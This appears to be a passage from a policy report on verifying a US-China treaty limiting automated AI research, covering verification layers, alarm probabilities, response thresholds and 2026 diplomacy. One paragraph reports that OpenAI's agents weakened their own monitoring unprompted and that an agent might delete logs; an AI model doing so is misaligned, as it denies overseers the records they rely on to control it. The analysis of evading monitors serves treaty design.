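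If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 287 people has a 94% chance of exposure within the year. With 10 people, the chance falls to about 10%. People's willingness to report matters even more than their number. If they reported at the rate of a Soviet organisation that had 30,000 employees and one serious disclosure in 15 years, a project with 287 people would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year. That estimate is too pessimistic because most of the Soviet employees didn't know what they were working on, but even if only a tenth of them knew, the chance would still be below 1%.

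Interviews become less effective for the same reason. In the earlier example, 30 of a laboratory's 800 researchers knew about an undeclared project. If agents did nearly all the work and only three people knew, 75 random interviews would have a 26% chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with 95% when 30 knew. Interviewing all 800 would expose the project 27% of the time, down from 96%. Wasil and colleagues list keeping an organisation small as a way to evade whistleblowers, and agents would let a small organisation do much more.

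Some people would still have to know about a heavily automated project. Baker and colleagues expect it to have leaders, and people to build and maintain its data centres. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but they would then be another person who knew about the violation. A verifier would need other evidence to confirm an agent's report, since whoever controls an agent can change what it says.

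When people stop doing work that still gets done, that is evidence of automation. Researchers know when their jobs change, even if they know nothing about the project that replaced them. Interviewers could ask each person what they did last week and what they did in the same week a year earlier. If staff who used to spend half their time designing experiments now spend almost none on it, while the laboratory runs twice as many experiments, someone or something else must be designing them. Colleagues abroad may also notice when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

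Researchers may have less work for ordinary reasons, such as a budget cut, a cancelled product or a move to another site. These explanations become less likely if the laboratory's models keep improving at the old pace or faster. A government could keep its researchers busy with pointless projects to hide the automation, as long as none of them mentioned it during a private visit. Former staff may be the best witnesses, because they no longer depend on the laboratory for a salary and may know which agents took over their tasks. The verifier would have to find them quickly, before their knowledge went out of date.

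## Which treaty rules the combined evidence could support

As agents take over research, fewer people remain who could tell an inspector about it, so no treaty could rely on interviews alone. Every other method has a gap that a determined state could exploit. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could check a whole agreement on its own if fully built. They call the layers "largely independent", which, if true, means that a state that gets past one layer still has to get past the other five.

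### The six layers

Baker and colleagues designed the layers for rules on large-scale training and deployment. If applied to automated research, the layers would have roughly these uses and weaknesses.

| Layer | What it could show | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which model and program ran | Stolen keys, hidden functions in the chip |
| Network taps | Whether recorded requests and answers are genuine | Data that goes around the taps, false labels |
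| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips were training, and for how long | Disguised workloads, small jobs |
| Whistleblowers | Secret orders, hidden projects, who leads the research | Fear, or very few people who know |
| Interviews | The same, plus gaps in the official account | Rehearsed answers, or very few people who know |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases, private messages | Good secrecy, or evidence too sensitive to share |

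A laboratory's logs would be part of the declaration that these layers test. Satellite images, public information and estimates of how fast a rival's models are improving would supplement them.

Baker and colleagues break compliance into four claims: the declared work ran as described, it obeyed the rules, the declared chips did nothing else, and no undeclared chips exist. A cheater will choose the claim that the verifier is worst at checking. If a regime catches 95% of false workload reports but only 20% of small hidden clusters, its chance of catching a careful cheater is about 20%. A state could also hide a little under each claim, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part lower than the limit for the whole.

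### Whether the layers fail separately

If each of the six layers caught 80% of violations and they failed independently, together they would miss about one violation in 16,000. But if one cheating plan in twenty could defeat every layer at once, the regime would miss at least one violation in twenty, about 800 times as many. Adding a seventh layer with the same weakness would not help.

With automated research, a state could install a few hundred undeclared chips and have three people run research agents on them. The hardware layers work only if the verifier knows where the chips are. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work depend on someone who knows about the project being willing to talk. The six layers therefore give the verifier little more than two chances to detect the project, by finding the chips or by finding an insider who will talk.

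The layers share weaknesses at declared sites too. The hardware can confirm that a job ran as recorded, but the verifier would probably use the same inspection software to judge the purpose of every job, so one good way of disguising a job's purpose could work everywhere. A government that frightens its researchers weakens both interviews and whistleblowing.

Baker and colleagues mention a possible defence against small hidden clusters. Secure chips could keep a model's parameters encrypted so that only other monitored chips could run it, which would prevent a hidden cluster from using the laboratory's best agents. This would be a valuable addition to any treaty on automated research, but it needs hardware more secure than any that exists today. It also wouldn't cover models whose parameters are already public, or copies made before the treaty.

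### What one alarm is worth

Even a good test raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory is breaking the treaty, and has a test that detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest laboratories. Among 2,000 such laboratories, 100 would be cheating and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 1,900 honest ones. After one alarm, the chance of a violation is therefore 80 in 175, or 46%.

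A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would flag 64 of those 80 cheats and about 5 of the 95 honest laboratories. After two alarms, the chance of a violation is 93%. In general,

odds of a violation after k alarms = (1/19) × 16ᵏ,

because the starting odds are 1 to 19 and a cheat is 16 times as likely as an honest laboratory to set off each test.

The 93% depends heavily on the two tests giving false alarms independently. A new cooling system that triggered a false alarm on the first sensor might trigger one on the second. If an honest laboratory that sets off the first test has a 50% chance of setting off the second, two alarms would mean only a 57% chance of a violation.

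A layer that raises no alarm also provides evidence. If all six layers were this accurate and independent, and two raised alarms while four did not, the chance of a violation would be under 3%. But the lack of an alarm is reassuring only if that layer could have detected the suspected violation. A power meter at a declared site would show nothing unusual whether or not a hidden cluster existed elsewhere.

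More layers also mean more false alarms. An honest laboratory that faced six such tests every quarter would have a 71% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year. A treaty would have to handle a single alarm as routine, or its members would be in almost constant dispute.

### From an alarm to a response

How likely a violation has to be before a government acts depends on what the action would cost if the suspicion were wrong. If acting against a real violation brings a benefit B, and acting against an innocent state does harm C, then acting is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above

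C / (B + C).

With invented values, a request for an explanation might do one unit of harm to an innocent state and nine units of good against a guilty one, so a 10% chance of guilt would justify it. A short-notice inspection might do one unit of harm and two of good, which would require a 33% chance. For sanctions, the ratio of harm to good might be four to one, which would require 80%. For an attack on a data centre, it might be 99 to one, which would require 99%. On these values, one alarm in the example would justify an inspection and two would justify sanctions, but even two would not justify an attack.

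Faster research would lower these thresholds, because delay would do more harm. If the benefit of stopping a real violation rose fourfold, sanctions would be worthwhile at a 50% probability of violation instead of 80%. Governments would then punish innocent states more often, even if the tests were just as accurate.

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, from mildest to most severe. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a specific point, apply a more intrusive method to part of a site, demand a temporary pause at a cluster, or impose partial penalties. Negotiators would also have to decide who can start an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an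 inspection needs 30 votes from that treaty's 51-member executive council. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule seems better for automated research, because a violator's allies could otherwise delay an inspection until it no longer mattered.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's compute. It adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. One of the plan's creators replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. The objection is serious because a government that puts the probability of a violation at 46% needs options between doing nothing and going to war.

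### Faults, cheating and disobedient agents

A faulty instrument may also cause an alarm. In September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion, somewhere near the South Atlantic. Its two light sensors disagreed in an unusual way, and a White House panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear test. Many intelligence analysts thought it was, and the dispute continues, largely because nobody found other evidence that settled it.

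A verifier in a data centre would have more ways to check. It could replace the suspect sensor, repeat the measurement and compare the time of the fault with logs and power readings. It could also look for a pattern over several incidents. Suppose a laboratory spends 10% of the year finishing a new model, and four of five monitoring failures fall within that time. If failures happened at random times, so many would fall in that period only about once in 2,200 cases. The cause could still be innocent, since equipment is more likely to fail when a laboratory is working it hardest. The verifier would therefore want to know whether the same equipment failed in other busy periods.

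A missing log would not prove that a person had ordered its deletion, because an AI agent might have deleted it unprompted. OpenAI's agents had weakened their own monitoring without being told to. A treaty could hold the laboratory responsible in either case, since cheaters would otherwise blame an agent. The response could still differ, with repairs and extra monitoring if an agent acted without authorisation, and penalties if a person ordered the deletion.

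The verifier also has to decide whether to blame the government or a company. Baker and colleagues suggest using a duty to report. A cloud provider or host government can usually detect a violation on its own territory before a foreign inspector can. If it reports promptly, the company probably acted alone. If it says nothing, it may be complicit. This presumption is sensible, but silence is weak proof of complicity because a government may have monitored its companies badly.

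### The four rules compared

The table shows how well the evidence a verifier could collect would support each kind of rule. The warning times are rough estimates for declared sites and assume the equipment and access are in place. The figures in brackets are the same times converted into months of progress at twice the old pace, roughly the pace METR estimated for Anthropic.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Readiness | Likely errors | Warning time |
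|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI research without human approval | Complete logs, traced changes, interviews | Interviews could start soon; confidential log checks need trials | Careless approvals pass; people take credit for agents' ideas | 1–2 months (2–4) |
| Cap on research compute | Chip counts, sorted workloads, accounts | Counts and accounts are usable now; checking the purpose of work is not | Research passes as customer work, or the reverse | 1–4 months (2–8) |
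| Wait before a new model does research | End date of training, model hashes, re-run samples | Suitable taps are at least a year away | Disputes over updates and safety exemptions | Days to weeks (under 2) |
| Duty to notify | An agreed measure of automation, logs, staff reports | Notices could start now, with weak checks | Late or vague notices, disputes over the level | 2–4 months (4–8) |

Of the three rules that restrict research, the compulsory wait looks easiest to verify at declared sites. The verifier mainly has to establish which model ran, which re-execution does well. If a forbidden model answered 1% of a laboratory's internal requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. An exemption for safety research would remove much of this advantage. The simplest version of the rule would allow only an agreed list of tests on the new model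 until the wait ended, though it would delay useful safety work and sales.

A ban on unapproved research is harder to enforce. Inspectors could probably prove blatant violations, such as agents launching large experiments with no approval, but they would have much more trouble proving that a laboratory's staff signed approvals without considering them.

Under a notification rule, the share of a laboratory's research that AI leads could rise past the threshold before a rival confirmed it. At Anthropic, that share grew by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. At that rate, if a laboratory had to give notice at 25% and a rival could confirm the figure only two to four months later, the true share might by then be 33% to 42%. The parties could set a lower threshold to allow for the delay.

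These warning times don't apply to a hidden cluster, which might go undetected for years. A treaty that began with notification and added a compulsory wait once the equipment was ready would be more credible than one that promised to find every research agent in the country.

### Why better evidence can be harder to accept

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that improving verification can make a treaty harder to agree on. His example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections would have given assurance, but also a chance for foreigners to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed that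 year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

Daley explains the episode with a theory from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state will join an arms control agreement only if it can see enough of its rival's activity to detect cheating, and only if its rival can't learn enough from the same access to gain an advantage in a later conflict. Sometimes no amount of access satisfies both conditions. This is most likely when states can't monitor each other from outside and when permitted and forbidden work share a building, as they do in an AI laboratory.

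Suppose a laboratory runs 600 research projects a year, and 4% of them would break the rule if it cheated. If its rival wants a 95% chance of detecting a violation, inspectors would need to trace about 75 projects. If the laboratory's government lets foreigners see no more than 30, the chance of detection is 71%, and the talks fail much as they did in 1963. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, the gap between what one side needs and what the other can tolerate.

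Privacy-preserving designs are meant to close that gap. If software in a sealed room reads every sampled project and people open only one in ten, inspectors could trace up to 300 projects while seeing only 30. Tracing anywhere from 75 to 300 projects would then suit both sides. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a similarly narrow rule for the American inspectors stationed at a Soviet missile plant, who X-rayed only containers big enough to hold a banned missile. Harack and colleagues expect early research on verification to reduce the security concerns that make states refuse access.

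Daley accepts that such designs help, but says they need "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He doubts anyone has shown this for a whole verification regime facing a hostile state. Even a series of simple reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, particularly if an intelligence agency combined them with satellite images and hiring data. Better AI would extract more from old records, so a state would have to worry about future analysis as well as today's.

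Daley describes a feedback loop. Fear of spying makes a state restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying.

The loop's strength would depend on the rule, and filtering should work much better for a compulsory wait than for a ban on unapproved research. To verify the wait, inspectors need the model's identity and the date it finished training, which a hash can establish without revealing how the model works. The ban would require them to verify who led the research, which means tracing the ideas that the laboratory wants to hide.

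### How much certainty is enough

Engineering alone cannot determine how much risk a government should accept. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a test ban used real technical doubts for political ends. One doubt was that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The science alone did not determine the standard either side applied. Opponents assumed the best conditions for the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to anyone caught.

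Governments would also read the same AI evidence differently. In the earlier example, an official who initially put the chance of a violation at 1% would raise it to 14% after one alarm. An official who started at 30% would raise it to 87% and might want sanctions at once. Governments could narrow the difference by using more accurate tests and agreeing in advance on what each result justifies.

Panda and McKeon warn that the more a technology could change the world, the harder governments find it to set worst cases aside. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. The equivalent fears in AI are that a superintelligence escapes control or that a rival crosses an important threshold first. No treaty could pass if negotiators insisted on ruling out every such case, because nobody can prove that a country has no hidden servers. Panda and McKeon also point out that the main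 obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

A more practical standard comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who in 1988 called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. This standard worked for missiles because a few hidden ones would barely have changed the military balance. For AI, nobody knows how small a violation could be and still be significant. If covert research on a thousand chips could produce a lasting advantage within months, it would be reasonable for states to plan for the worst case. If that would take years, a treaty could tolerate small violations and focus on large ones.

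Daley thinks a limited bargain is most plausible when neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A state that expected its own lead to be decisive would gain little from giving its rival a warning. He insists that the warning come early. A regime "provides information, not a warning", he writes, if it detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

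### Time and money

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya estimates that network taps would add at most about 1.5% to the cost of a data centre. A staff of 500 inspectors and engineers at $300,000 each (both figures are invented) would cost $150 million a year. Reproducible software might cost more, since an overhead of 5% would use $2.5 billion of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026.

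Time is scarcer, because the hardware layers still need a lot of development and testing. There have been some pilots, such as the confidential safety tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chips' security features. These tests involved a willing company, so they are weak evidence of how the features would hold up against a hostile government.

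Rival states can do some of this work together before they agree on a treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping progress on arms control. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests entered into force in 1990, after the two countries agreed on how to measure them. Another group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for the later test ban. Daley cites that group as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but says AI would need much shorter cycles.

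### What governments and companies have said

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit automated research or inspect each other's laboratories. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries' only earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that diplomats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

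Opinions differ on how ambitious that dialogue should be. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices and advise against arms-control-style negotiations. Later in July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, calling on the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American policy institute, wants the government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and Amodo similarly argues for funding the tools. The two approaches could be compatible, since a joint test of a network tap would be a technical exchange that also prepares for a treaty.

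In September, Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown was poorly received in Beijing, partly because his essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

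These complaints affect which rule to choose. Capping capabilities research at 5% of compute would have left OpenAI with about 85,000 H100-equivalents for that research at the end of 2025. The same cap applied to all the AI chips in China would have allowed about 100,000 for the whole country. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. China might see such threats as confirmation of the commerce ministry's charge. Requiring both sides to wait for the same length of time would preserve the American lead less obviously than a percentage cap, but it would not remove that lead.

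Later in September, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents at a Washington summit that produced no other major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If the two governments settled those points, they could also use the channel to notify each other when a laboratory reached an agreed level of automation.

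Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the summit on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This resembles a ban on research without human approval, but it concerns weapons, and Bessent described no way to verify it. That same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again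 in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

On November 24, twelve Chinese and Western experts went further than their governments by publishing a paper on how the United States and China could verify each other's commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad aims into specific claims that someone can check, and discusses methods based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure. The experts caution that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and work with officials and companies. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but it gives the official dialogue a jointly written starting point on verification.
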